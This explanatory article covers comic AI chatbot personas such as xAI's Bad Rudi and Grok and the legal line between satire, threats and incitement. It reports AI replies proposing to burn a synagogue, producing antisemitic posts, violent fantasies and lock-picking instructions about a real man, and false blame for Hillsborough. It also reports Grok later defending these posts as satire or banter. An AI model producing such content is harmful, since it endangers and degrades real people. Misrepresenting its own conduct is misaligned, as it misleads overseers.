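# Transgressive comedy characters in AI models and the line between invented chaos and incitement against real targets

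## Comic chatbot characters and what went wrong when they met real targets

A chatbot character, or persona, is a named voice with set traits in which an AI model speaks, such as a pirate, a patient tutor or a foul-mouthed animal that dreams of anarchy. Some of these characters are offensive on purpose. Their humour is transgressive comedy, which gets laughs by breaking rules of decency, safety or respect. Human performers have long used it too, but a stand-up comedian decides before the show whether to joke about a real massacre or a real neighbour, while a chatbot composes each line in reply to a user who can name any real person.

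The most important distinction for such a character is therefore between invented chaos and real targets. Invented chaos is violence or disorder that the character proposes within a fiction, against people or places that don't exist, such as a plot to drown an imaginary kingdom in custard. A real target is an actual person, group, institution or place that a listener could identify. Changing a single noun can turn a line about invented chaos into one about a real target. Several well-documented cases come from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok runs as an app and also answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network.

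### How a character is laid over a model

Every such character runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The raw model has no settled personality and will continue a sermon or a bar fight with equal fluency. Developers build the familiar polite assistant on top of it. In *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact gives the example of a leading assistant whose safety layers were the only reason it refused to name the easiest crime to commit. By the same reasoning, Full Fact argues, an unrestrained chatbot is the product of "more human interference, not less".

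The easiest way to add a character is through the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's messages. Each time the user writes something, the software joins the instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text, and the model continues it. If the instructions describe a drunken pirate, the most likely continuation is what a drunken pirate would answer. With other instructions, the same model drafts business emails. These prompts can read like notes to an actor. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes one that calls for "an ELEVATED and WILD voice" for a conspiracy theorist.

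A developer can also train the character into the model by collecting many sample conversations in the right voice and adjusting the model's internal numbers until similar replies become more probable. The character then persists without any instructions, but correcting it takes another round of training, whereas anyone with access can rewrite a prompt in minutes.

The voice and avatar come last. Speech software reads the text aloud while an animated figure moves along with it. Both affect how the audience receives a line much more than which line the model produces. xAI's red panda shows that these layers can be separated. According to *Rudi*, on the fan site Tech Dev Notes, the child-friendly Good Rudi and the profane Bad Rudi look identical and differ only in voice, mannerisms and personality.

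### The red panda

xAI introduced the panda on 14 July 2025 as one of its first two "companions", alongside a flirtatious anime girl named Ani. The launch coverage spells the name Rudy. Musk changed it to Rudi the same day, because the character was so rude, and announced that he was tuning it to be "less scary and more funny", as The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk adjusts Grok's AI panda after its foul-mouthed roasts* (2025) records. Much of what users met at first was plain insult comedy. One who asked the panda "what's up" got "the sky" for an answer, then a crack about living in her mother's basement. Desmarais (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend*, passes on the character's description of itself as "batshit".

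It also proposed schemes. The Independent's *Musk's AI company testing two 'companions'*, drawing on tests and user videos that NBC News reviewed, mentions one to overthrow the Pope and another to steal a yacht in California. These are familiar jokes about a small furry animal with ambitions far beyond its means. Although the Pope is a real target, no listener could carry out the plan, and the line expresses no contempt for Catholics.

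Amanda Silberling, a reporter at TechCrunch, then suggested going to a synagogue instead, and Bad Rudi, the panda, agreed at once. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reproduces the reply, which proposed to "crash it, light it up, and dance in the flames" and included a fart joke and a promise to moon the rabbi. In another answer, the character talked about bombing a technology conference, explaining that "Chaos picks no favorites".

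The synagogue line follows the same comic pattern as the yacht line: someone suggests an outing, and the panda agrees at once with enthusiasm, escalates and ends with a bit of bottom humour. Silberling's message contained no violence; she only suggested a place, and the panda added the destruction, as it always does. That habit is slapstick when the target is a yacht with no particular owner, but here it produces a proposal to burn down a Jewish house of worship, and people do attack synagogues. The panda would have said much the same about a conference centre, but a congregation that hears the line has no reason to find that comforting.

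The Independent reports that both companions, including Bad Rudi, took a suitably negative view of Nazis when NBC News raised the subject, a week after Grok itself had praised Hitler. Yet Bad Rudi could also propose setting fire to a synagogue. This is probably because the model had a well-rehearsed opinion to give when asked about Nazism, but treated a suggestion to visit a synagogue as a cue to continue a comedy routine, where nothing prompted it to produce that opinion. A developer who checked only the character's stated views would have found little wrong.

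### The "vulgar" football roasts

The second episode was a trend on X in early March 2026, in which users asked Grok itself, rather than the panda character, for "vulgar" comments and told it to spare nobody. Elliott's LBC report, *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, describes streams of public replies full of racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. But the posts that led clubs to complain formally were about football.

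A roast is a run of comic insults aimed at one person, traditionally with that person's consent. Ilsley's *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X over posts* reports that one user asked Grok to "vulgarly roast the brother killer Diogo Jota". Jota, a Liverpool and Portugal forward, had died the previous summer in a car crash in Spain that also killed his brother. Another user asked for a vulgar post about Liverpool mentioning Hillsborough, the stadium where a crowd crush at a 1989 cup semi-final led to the deaths of 97 of the club's supporters. A third told Grok to "really try to offend" Manchester United's fans, and Grok produced a post about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight players. An account in the colours of Celtic, a Glasgow club, asked for vulgarity about Rangers, another Glasgow club, and added "don't hold back". Grok's reply was about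 the 1971 disaster at Rangers' Ibrox stadium, which killed 66 people, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

Two of these posts also contained false or unfounded accusations. Grok blamed Liverpool's own supporters for Hillsborough and Rangers as a club for the Ibrox deaths. The police had originally blamed the Liverpool supporters, and bereaved families spent decades disproving that story. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that a court quashed the verdicts of accidental death in 2012 and that new inquests reached a verdict of unlawful killing in April 2016. Comic exaggeration works only if the audience can tell it from a claim of fact, and swearing alone doesn't show that a slander many people once believed is meant as a joke.

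It is hard to tell from the press reports how much of this the users asked for, though they certainly wanted cruelty. Sports Illustrated's *'Sickening, Irresponsible'—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* reports that they requested references to the tragedies. But Ilsley's account of the Manchester United prompt mentions only the wish to offend, which would mean that Grok brought up the air crash without being asked. In the prompts as quoted, no user asks for a false account of who caused Hillsborough.

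Both clubs complained to X. Sports Illustrated says the posts came down later that Sunday, 8 March, but Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reports that some were still visible on Monday. Sky Sports noticed that some requests containing the word "vulgar" no longer got an answer, possibly because somebody had blocked particular terms. If so, the fix was crude, since users can ask for the same thing in other words.

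The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said that the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful internet content, covers chatbots that let users share what they generate. Rangers and the regulator Ofcom also knew of the posts. Wifredo Fernández, who handles government affairs for X, happened to be testifying in Parliament that Monday, at the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026) hearing. According to the transcript, he described X as a global town square and "sometimes the local pub", with plenty of banter. When the chair, Emily Thornberry, later raised the Hillsborough messages, he called them "unacceptable generated responses" and told her that X had acted on the posts and that its engineers were investigating.

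Grok's own replies to angry users instead defended the Hillsborough post. Elliott quotes one that called it a "prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter". Grok also claimed that the post was not hate speech in UK law because "Football club fans aren't protected", and it dismissed the prosecutions of fans who chant about Hillsborough at matches as a different context. A chatbot's account of its own conduct is more generated text, so it is poor evidence of why the model did something or what the company thinks. The defence still deserves an answer because human developers could be tempted to use it.

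Users asked for these posts, which matters when assigning blame and distinguishes them from anything Grok might have posted unprompted. But that doesn't help the families of the dead, who had asked for nothing and could read the posts. Almost every chatbot output, good or bad, is something a user wanted, so a user's request can't distinguish an acceptable joke from an unacceptable one. Grok's argument about protected groups has a similar gap, because a post that doesn't meet a legal definition of hate speech may still be false, or something a company shouldn't want its product to publish.

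### "Pure satire"

On 8 July 2025, six days before the panda arrived, Grok posted a string of antisemitic messages on X and began calling itself "MechaHitler". It later defended the name as "pure satire", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Satire is ridicule that uses exaggeration or irony to criticise conduct, power or belief, and it is hard to see what these posts criticised. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers complained that Grok had praised Hitler, endorsed violence against Jews and repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

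xAI's explanation is instructive for anyone who writes characters. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced it on his blog. The company's engineers ran ablations, which means taking out parts of a system and watching what changes, and traced the behaviour to three instructions in the prompt. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to pick up the tone and context of the post it was answering and reflect them, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of the three mentions Jews or Hitler, and a comedy writer might put any of them in a brief without a second thought. Together they gave Grok licence to offend and told it to take its cue from whoever was talking. Musk's own summary, which CBS News quotes, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

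That week, users also prompted Grok about a private individual, the Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil. It answered with violent rape fantasies about him and instructions for picking the lock on his front door, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). A gunman had killed a Minnesota lawmaker a few weeks earlier.

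### What changed between the harmless lines and the harmful ones

Rudeness does not explain which of these replies did damage. The part of the synagogue reply that MediaPost prints contains nothing coarser than "fart", while many of Bad Rudi's filthier remarks to its users did no evident damage. The cases differed in three other ways.

One factor was whether the target was real. A user who hears about a synagogue can think of the nearest one, but a yacht somewhere in California could be anyone's or invented. Dead people count as real targets because the relatives and supporters who mourn them are alive. But the Pope joke shows that a joke about a real target can be acceptable, and a character that could never mention anything real would be dull.

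It also matters what a line does to its target. It can mock, as when the panda jeers at the person who chose to talk to it. It can degrade, by treating someone as deserving contempt for who they are or what happened to them, as the Jota and Munich posts did. Or it can urge, by proposing that somebody go and do harm. Bad Rudi's "Let's" takes this form, even if nobody took it for a serious plan. The Stancil posts were worse because they included lock-picking instructions, which a reader who is not joking could use. The closer a line comes to urging harm, the more easily it becomes dangerous when the target is real.

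The last difference was the audience. Bad Rudi talked to one user at a time, and only after that user had turned on the vulgar version in the settings. Grok's football posts went out on a public network where any Liverpool supporter could come across them. But Bad Rudi's audience was less restricted than the settings suggest. Desmarais found the app still listed as suitable for teenagers, or for ages 12 and up, after the launch, and Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that in long conversations even Good Rudi began answering in the adult companions' voices. Users had also spread Bad Rudi's insults widely across X, to people who had never opted in, before Musk announced that he was toning the character down.

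## What the law counts as incitement, threat or protected satire

Courts were deciding whether violent remarks were really jokes long before chatbots existed. The leading cases all concern human speakers, and who is liable when a machine writes the words is a separate question.

Incitement is speech that urges other people to commit violence or another crime or, in many countries, to hate a group. A threat is a statement that the speaker intends to commit violence, and it can frighten the victim even if no violence follows. A prosecutor could try to treat Bad Rudi's synagogue line as either, since "Let's" is both an invitation to a companion to join in the violence and a warning to the congregation. In such a case, satire is usually raised as a reason not to take the words literally, or as a form of expression that deserves extra protection.

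### Incitement in the United States

The US First Amendment stops the government from punishing most speech, including much hateful speech. The modern test for incitement comes from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally on a farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross, with only the news crew present. In a speech, Brandenburg said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing the white race, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

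The justices overturned the conviction. They held that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is "likely to incite ...". A prosecutor therefore has to show that the speaker meant to bring about a crime, more or less immediately, and that the crime was likely to happen. Teaching that violence is right, or even necessary, is lawful, and the court distinguished it from "preparing a group for violent action".

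*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strictly the U.S. Supreme Court read the word "imminent". A sheriff and his deputies had just cleared 100 to 150 antiwar demonstrators off a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess, standing at the roadside, said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later", or possibly "again", and the sheriff arrested him. Two witnesses testified that Hess was facing the crowd but did not seem to be urging it back into the road or talking to anyone in particular. The justices said he was at best counselling "present moderation" and at worst advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time". They added that someone who addresses no particular person or group isn't advocating any action in the normal sense.

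Justice Rehnquist dissented, joined by two colleagues. He argued that a loud sentence to a crowd that has just lost a confrontation with the police can easily be an exhortation, and that the trial court was entitled to hear it as one. He had a point, because the same words could be a call to charge or a grumble, and someone reading the written record can't tell which. People who judge a chatbot's reply from a screenshot have the same difficulty.

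Most comic incitement falls far short of this test. To meet it, a comedian who proposes arson from the stage would have to want listeners to commit it, and the listeners would have to be ready to do so soon.

### Threats, hyperbole and recklessness

American law defines a "true threat" as a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence, and the First Amendment doesn't protect it. The word "serious" matters most to comedians. The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Watts v. United States* (1969) was an 18-year-old who had joined a discussion of police brutality during a rally at the Washington Monument. He told the group he would not report for his army physical, and that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, "the first man I want to get in my sights" was President Lyndon Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president.

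The Supreme Court ordered Watts acquitted, calling his remark "political hyperbole" and a crude way of stating opposition to the president. He was speaking at a political debate, the threat depended on an event he had sworn would never happen, and both he and his listeners laughed. The laughter was evidence of how the people present understood him. A user laughing alone at a chatbot's reply is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how the people in the joke would have taken it.

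Justice Douglas, who agreed with the result, described older prosecutions of this kind in his opinion. A fifteenth-century innkeeper is said to have promised to make his son "heir to the Crown", which was the name of his inn. The authorities hanged, drawn and quartered him for imagining the king's death. In a later case, Luther Baldwin watched a crowd in Newark salute President John Adams with a cannon and said he didn't care "if they fired through his ass". A federal court fined him and jailed him until he paid.

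*Watts* left open what a speaker has to know about the effect of his words. The Supreme Court answered that question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which did not involve comedy. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to the musician Coles Whalen, who never replied and repeatedly blocked him. Some were openly hostile, such as "Die", while others would have been unremarkable from a friend. Whalen was frightened enough to cancel performances. According to Howe's *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*, Counterman was sentenced to four and a half years, and the justices voted 7–2 to overturn his conviction because the Colorado courts had applied the wrong test.

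The test for a punishable threat has two parts. Whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, regardless of what the speaker intended. To punish the speaker, the state must also prove that he was at least reckless, meaning that he was aware of a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence and said them anyway. Justice Kagan required this proof because of the chilling effect, in which people who fear that a court will misread them keep quiet about things they have every right to say. Justice Sotomayor thought recklessness was too low a bar for threats in general, since it could criminalize a drunken joke or violent song lyrics sent by a teenager. Justice Barrett, in dissent, would have asked only how a reasonable listener who knew the full context would understand the words.

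Under this rule, a comedian who never realised that his routine might frighten anybody is safe, even if it did. But if a congregation writes to tell him that a routine about its building has alarmed people, and he then sends them a recording of it, he will find it harder to say that he was unaware of the risk.

### Parody of public figures

A joke that threatens nobody can still lead to a lawsuit. In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a parody of an advertisement for Campari. In the real ads, celebrities talked suggestively about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. In the parody, the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine warned readers in small print at the bottom not to take it seriously.

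A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no one could reasonably take the ad as a description of real events, but it awarded him $100,000 for emotional distress, plus punitive damages of $50,000 each from the magazine and its publisher. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure suing for emotional distress over a caricature must prove that the publisher made a false statement of fact, either knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was true. Proving that the publisher meant to hurt the target is not enough, because political cartoonists have long meant to do so.

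The judges called the parody "at best a distant cousin" of the great political cartoons, and said that public debate would probably suffer little or no harm if a principled standard could separate the two. They doubted that such a standard existed, and were certain that "outrageous" wasn't one, because it would let jurors award damages according to their own tastes.

The ad was protected partly because it was unbelievable. Grok's Hillsborough post would be harder to defend that way, because people had believed the accusation. The ruling also covers only public figures and officials, so it gives a comic character much less protection when a user names a former girlfriend or a teacher.

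### When humour failed in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, so a speaker normally goes there after losing in every court at home. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and are "necessary in a democratic society". The judges leave national authorities some discretion, called the margin of appreciation, in deciding what is necessary. Article 17 withdraws protection altogether from people who use Convention rights to destroy the rights of others.

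Denis Leroy drew cartoons for *Ekaitza*, a left-wing Basque weekly in Bayonne. On 11 September 2001, he handed in a drawing of two planes and collapsing towers with the caption "We had all dreamed of it... Hamas did it," a parody of a Sony slogan. The paper printed it two days later. French courts convicted him of complicity in glorifying terrorism and fined him €1,500.

In *Affaire Leroy c. France* (2008), Leroy lost under Article 10, although the European Court of Human Rights had first refused to apply Article 17. The judges distinguished his intended message, the destruction of American imperialism, from racism, antisemitism or Islamophobia, and they didn't consider the cartoon an unequivocal enough justification of terrorism. ECHR Blog's *judgment on apology of terrorism* (2008) points out that Article 17 had until then come up mainly in Holocaust denial cases.

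The picture alone might have passed as a comment on the fall of an empire, but the judges found that with the caption it glorified the violence. They approved the French appeal court's reasoning that "dreamed" made mass killing sound like a wish come true and "we" put the cartoonist on the side of the killers. Bad Rudi's "Let's" is also in the first-person plural. Leroy had explained in the next issue that he wanted to draw the fall of symbols and hadn't thought about human pain, but the judges held that a later explanation could not erase what the caption expressed. They accepted that the cartoon was satire, which exaggerates by nature, but held that satirists have "duties and responsibilities" like everybody else.

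The judges also counted the date and place against him, because the world was still in shock and the region had its own terrorist problem. They wrote that readers' reactions could stir up violence and showed a plausible effect on public order. That is the weakest part of the judgment, which mentions no violence that followed. The paper's editorial referred only to readers who were upset or shocked.

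Leroy complained that a national television puppet show had parodied the same advertisement in similar terms a few weeks later and was not prosecuted. The court found no discrimination. Its ruling allows France to punish one joke without requiring it to punish similar ones, so a producer does not learn much from it about which jokes are safe.

In the next case, a man had a T-shirt printed for his nephew's third birthday. The front read "je suis une bombe", which means "I am a bomb" but is also slang for "I am gorgeous". The back read "Jihad, born on 11 September", which was the boy's real name and birthday. The boy wore the shirt to nursery school at his uncle's request, and staff noticed the words while dressing him. According to the legal research service Lexploria, a first court acquitted the uncle, noting that only two people had seen the slogans. An appeal court then convicted him of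 glorifying homicidal crimes and gave him a suspended sentence of two months and a €4,000 fine.

The Strasbourg judges unanimously found no violation in the uncle's case, *Z.B. v. France*, summarised in the European Court of Human Rights' *Information Note on the Court's case-law* (2021). They again declined to use Article 17, but the uncle didn't claim to be contributing to a public debate, which widened the state's discretion. Terrorists had killed three children at a French school only months earlier, and he had used a three-year-old, who couldn't understand the message, to carry it into a place full of small children. The judges did not think his lack of links to any terrorist movement made the message less serious. They criticised France's highest court for giving such brief reasons.

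The whole audience was two adults at a nursery school, so the ruling is hard to accept as one about danger. It makes more sense as one about dignity and public feeling after a massacre, where the size of the audience matters less. The academic blog Strasbourg Observers (2021) called the judgment "uninspiring and even flawed" because it deferred so heavily to the French authorities. The free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 had intervened in the case to defend a freedom to joke, "even in bad taste".

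The case of the comedian Dieudonné M'Bala M'Bala never reached a weighing of interests. At the end of a show in Paris in December 2008, he called Robert Faurisson, whom French courts had repeatedly convicted for denying the Holocaust, onto the stage and had the audience applaud him. An actor in striped concentration-camp pyjamas with a yellow star then gave Faurisson a prize for "unfrequentability and insolence", according to the Estonian human rights guide Inimõigustegiid's *M'Bala M'Bala v. France*. Dieudonné had promised to outdo an earlier show that critics had called the biggest antisemitic rally since the Second World War. A Paris court fined him €10,000 for publicly insulting Jews.

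The European Court of Human Rights' *M'Bala M'Bala v. France* (2015) notes that Dieudonné had also stood for the European Parliament, the second time on an "anti-Zionist list". The American Society of International Law quotes the judges' conclusion that during this scene the show "could no longer be seen as entertainment". Cranmer (2015), in *Article 10 ECHR does not protect anti-Semitic views*, explains that Dieudonné was trying to use Article 10 against the purpose of the Convention, so Article 17 removed its protection and the court dismissed his complaint without examining whether the fine was proportionate. Presenting the material as an artistic production made no difference. The judges looked at the scene's purpose, and the guest of honour's string of convictions for Holocaust denial left little doubt about it.

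### Jokes that courts let through

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg does sometimes protect satire. In 2008 a farmer at an agricultural show refused to shake hands with the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, who told him, roughly, "get lost, you prick". The phrase became famous, and later that year the activist Hervé Eon held up a placard with the same words during a presidential visit. A French court fined him for insulting the head of state. Human Rights Law Centre's *European court rejects double standard for freedom of expression in France* describes his successful appeal to Strasbourg in *Eon v. France* (2013). Irish Examiner's *Court rules in favour of man who insulted Sarkozy* says he had turned the president's "own words against him". The placard quoted the most powerful politician in the country to mock his conduct, and nobody could have taken it for praise of violence.

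The British case closest to chatbot comedy is *Chambers v. DPP* (2012), known as the Twitter joke trial. In January 2010, snow closed Robin Hood Airport in Yorkshire about a week before Paul Chambers was due to fly from there. He told his Twitter followers that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, otherwise he was "blowing the airport sky high!!" An airport manager found the tweet days later, and security staff graded the threat as not credible. A magistrates' court still convicted Chambers of sending a message "of a menacing character" over a public network, and he lost his first appeal.

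The High Court quashed Chambers's conviction. The judges reasoned that a message isn't menacing if the people who receive it, or who might reasonably be expected to see it, would dismiss it as a silly joke or empty banter. Chambers had tweeted under his own name, and his followers were not alarmed. He had also given the airport more than a week's notice, which is seldom the case with real bombings. The tweet's wording and its readers' reaction were enough to clear him, even though he had named a real airport and proposed bombing it.

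A Berlin court reached a similar result in July 2025. After a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania in July 2024, the German satirist Sebastian Hotz, who posts as El Hotzo, wrote on X that Trump was like the last bus, unfortunately just missed. He added that he thought it fantastic when fascists died. Prosecutors charged him with publicly approving of a crime in a way that could disturb the peace. The Tiergarten district court acquitted him, treating the posts as satire, however tasteless. Because this is a first-instance decision that prosecutors can appeal, it carries much less authority than the Strasbourg judgments. The outcome also differs from that in *Leroy*, although both men made light of a real attack within days of it. Leroy's caption, however, celebrated the killing of thousands of civilians, while Hotz mocked a single politician who had survived.

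### The six factors of the Rabat Plan

International human rights law adds a duty to the freedom. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Governments have used that vague language against critics and minorities. The UN human rights office therefore convened a series of expert workshops, which ended in Morocco in October 2012 with the Rabat Plan of Action. It isn't binding, but courts, UN bodies and some internet companies draw on it. It sets a high threshold for criminal punishment and gives six factors for judging whether a statement reaches it:

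- **Context:** the social and political situation when the person spoke, and especially whether violence against the group is already going on.
- **Speaker:** the person's standing, above all with the audience in question.
- **Intent:** whether the person meant to incite. Negligence and recklessness are not enough, and neither is merely passing material on.
- **Content and form:** how provocative and direct the words are, and in what style and form the speaker puts them.
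- **Extent:** how public the statement was, how many people it reached and how often, and whether they were in a position to act on it.
- **Likelihood, including imminence:** whether there was a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in causing action against the group. The action need not actually happen.

The plan assigns no points to these factors, and each affects how much the others matter. When an unknown comedian delivers a crude insult in a half-empty club, the content may suggest incitement, but the speaker's standing and the size of the audience barely do. The same words from a popular preacher, on national radio, in a town where mobs have been attacking the group's shops, could meet every condition. Context matters a great deal because it determines both how listeners understand an ambiguous phrase and how likely they are to act on it. Reach alone is a poor guide,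 because a joke can reach millions of people without moving any of them to act, and a single message to twenty armed men may be enough to incite violence.

The factor on form can protect satire, because an openly exaggerated style makes it harder to infer an intent to incite. The plan also separates speech that deserves criminal punishment from speech that might justify a civil claim or an administrative penalty. A third category of speech should carry no legal sanction but still raises concern about tolerance, civility and respect for others. Much of what a badly designed comic character produces falls into this third category.

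### One line under three tests

Suppose a human comedian performs as a foul-mouthed anarchist badger. One night he shouts, "Let's burn down the Temple of the Moon Weasels and toast marshmallows!" On another night he replaces the temple with "a synagogue", and on a third he names the synagogue two streets from the club. Each time, the audience laughs and goes home.

| What the badger proposes to burn | US Supreme Court tests | Strasbourg, if a state convicts him | Rabat threshold |
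|---|---|---|---|
| An invented temple | Protected | Conviction almost certainly violates Article 10 | Doesn't apply |
| "A synagogue", no particular one | Protected | Uncertain, and dependent on timing and context | Not met |
| A named synagogue nearby | Very probably protected | Conviction has a fair chance of standing | Probably not met |

Replacing the invented temple with the real one changes little under *Brandenburg*, because the performer isn't trying to get anyone to commit arson and nobody is about to. The same chant could become incitement if he led it outside the building, in front of an angry crowd with petrol cans. The name matters more for the law of threats, because particular people might now hear the line as being about them. In the club, the costume and the audience's laughter count against treating the line as a threat, as the crowd's laughter did in *Watts*. But if he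 phoned the synagogue at midnight and said it in the badger's voice, he would have trouble claiming he hadn't noticed the risk of terrifying whoever answered.

In Strasbourg the important step comes earlier, in the move from the invented temple to "a synagogue", because that phrase identifies Jews even without naming a building. The joke makes no point about anyone's conduct or beliefs, so it doesn't contribute to public debate, and the state gets the wider discretion it had in the T-shirt case. If the comedian told it a week after an arson attack on a synagogue and received a modest fine, the reasoning in *Leroy* would support the conviction. A conviction would be considerably harder to defend if he told it at a calmer time to adults who had bought tickets to see an anarchist badger. Naming the building gives the state further arguments about public order and the rights of the people who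 pray there. Article 17 would probably not apply, since it wasn't applied even to the cartoon or the T-shirt, and a single line falls well short of honouring a Holocaust denier on stage.

The Rabat factors are mixed here. The line is direct and targets a religious group, but the speaker has no authority over anyone, the audience is small and, most importantly, he doesn't mean it. A named building nearby makes an attack slightly easier to imagine, and recent violence would make it easier still, but the line falls short of a crime because he lacks intent.

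Much of the disagreement comes from how each test treats intent. "I was only joking" is a claim about intent, so it helps most where the law gives intent the most weight. The Rabat Plan requires intent, and the American incitement test also requires that the speaker be aiming at a crime. For threats, American law accepts recklessness. In *Leroy*, the judges agreed with the French courts that the cartoonist's personal motives were irrelevant, and judged the caption by what it expressed.

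The tests also cover different harms. The American test concerns a crime that is likely to happen next. The Strasbourg court considers that too, but also the dignity of victims and a joke's effect on a tense region or a grieving country, which are harms that can occur even if no listener acts. The Supreme Court decides what no American government may punish, whereas the Strasbourg court sets a minimum of protection and leaves states free to tolerate more. The law therefore varies within Europe, and the badger could tell the named-synagogue joke without consequences in one member state and pay a fine in another.

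### Lawful lines that a company should still not ship

These tests determine when a government may fine or imprison people for what they say, so passing even the most permissive one doesn't settle whether a developer should ship a joke. Courts knowingly protect some worthless speech because punishing all of it would also deter people from saying things that deserve a hearing, as the Court all but said in *Hustler*. A company that leaves the synagogue line out of its product imprisons nobody and doesn't deter citizens from voicing their opinions, so it doesn't need a standard that a jury could apply fairly to every cartoonist in the country. It can leave the joke out because it judges that the harm to the people in it outweighs the joke's value.

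Employers of human comedians often make that decision. The Berlin public broadcaster RBB stopped working with Hotz within days of his posts about Trump, a year before the court acquitted him. The acquittal didn't settle whether RBB was right, because the judge was deciding whether Hotz had committed a crime.

A chatbot also lacks much of the context that makes a human performer's line lawful. Watts could see the people he was talking to, and Chambers had followers who knew how he talked. The badger knows that his audience is in a comedy club and will notice if the laughter stops. A model that produces the same line for a million users can't identify the teenagers, the members of the congregation, or the person who has been brooding about that building for months. The reply would pass the American test for almost all of them, but the developer has no reliable way to find the exception before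 the model replies.

But a company that bans everything legally doubtful will have a badger who can't mention a church, a president or an airport, and it will have banned jokes like Eon's placard along with ones like Dieudonné's prize-giving. Jokes about the powerful have the strongest claim to protection in both legal systems, and a sensible company would allow them too. The synagogue line has no such claim. It criticises nothing the congregation has done, and the badger would lose none of his character if the Temple of the Moon Weasels replaced the synagogue.

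## Who answers in law for what a comic character says

The American tests for incitement and threats both depend partly on the speaker's state of mind, so a court could ask a human comedian what he meant. A chatbot has no mind that a court recognises and is not a legal person, so nobody can charge or sue it. Probably nobody at xAI had seen Bad Rudi's synagogue line in advance, and the reporter hadn't asked for it.

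Lawyers therefore look for a person or company connected closely enough to the words to be held responsible for them. The user who typed the prompt is often the easiest to blame, because the prompt shows what he wanted. If he names a neighbour, asks for a threat and sends the result, using a chatbot is no more of an excuse than using a ghostwriter. But a reply can go far beyond the prompt, and in a private chat the user may be the only person who reads it.

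The user who publishes a reply may not be the one who prompted it, for instance when someone posts a friend's screenshot. The person posting it has read the words first, which the company generally hasn't. His purpose also matters, since journalists repeated the synagogue line to criticise it. When Grok answers on X, prompting and publishing are almost the same act because the reply is public as soon as it appears.

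The company that wrote the character chose its instructions and decided to release it. It seldom knows beforehand exactly what the character will say, but it may know what kind of line to expect. The platform that hosts the result usually has a better excuse, because it carries enormous numbers of posts by other people. X can't use that excuse so easily for Grok, since one corporate group makes the chatbot and runs the network. Beck and Nussbaum (2026), in *KI ohne Verantwortung?* ("AI without responsibility?"), discuss this concentration of power in connection with Grok's sexualised images of real women and minors. They treat it as a test of how far criminal law can reach the operators of private infrastructure.

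### The Swiss finance minister's complaint

On 10 March 2026, a user on X asked Grok in German to roast Karin Keller-Sutter, Switzerland's finance minister and its president the year before. He called her "my favourite chick" and asked for crude street language, according to The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026). Grok wrote a string of obscenities about the minister and her work. It then asked whether the user wanted something more extreme or a different target, as Hirt and Luthi report in *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post*. The user had deleted the chat and the post by 12 March. He told the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* that it had been a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do.

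Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult with the Bern public prosecutor's office on 20 March. The complaint is against persons unknown, which leaves the prosecutors to decide whom to pursue. Her spokesperson said they should examine whether those responsible at X had violated a duty of care, or had made Grok available knowing that people could use it to commit crimes, or even intending them to. The Bern office has confirmed that it opened an investigation, as Swissinfo reports in *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint*.

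Defamation in Swiss law concerns damaging allegations of fact, and an absurd exaggeration may not contain any. The separate offence of insult covers plain expressions of contempt, so a joke can be a crime even if nobody believes it.

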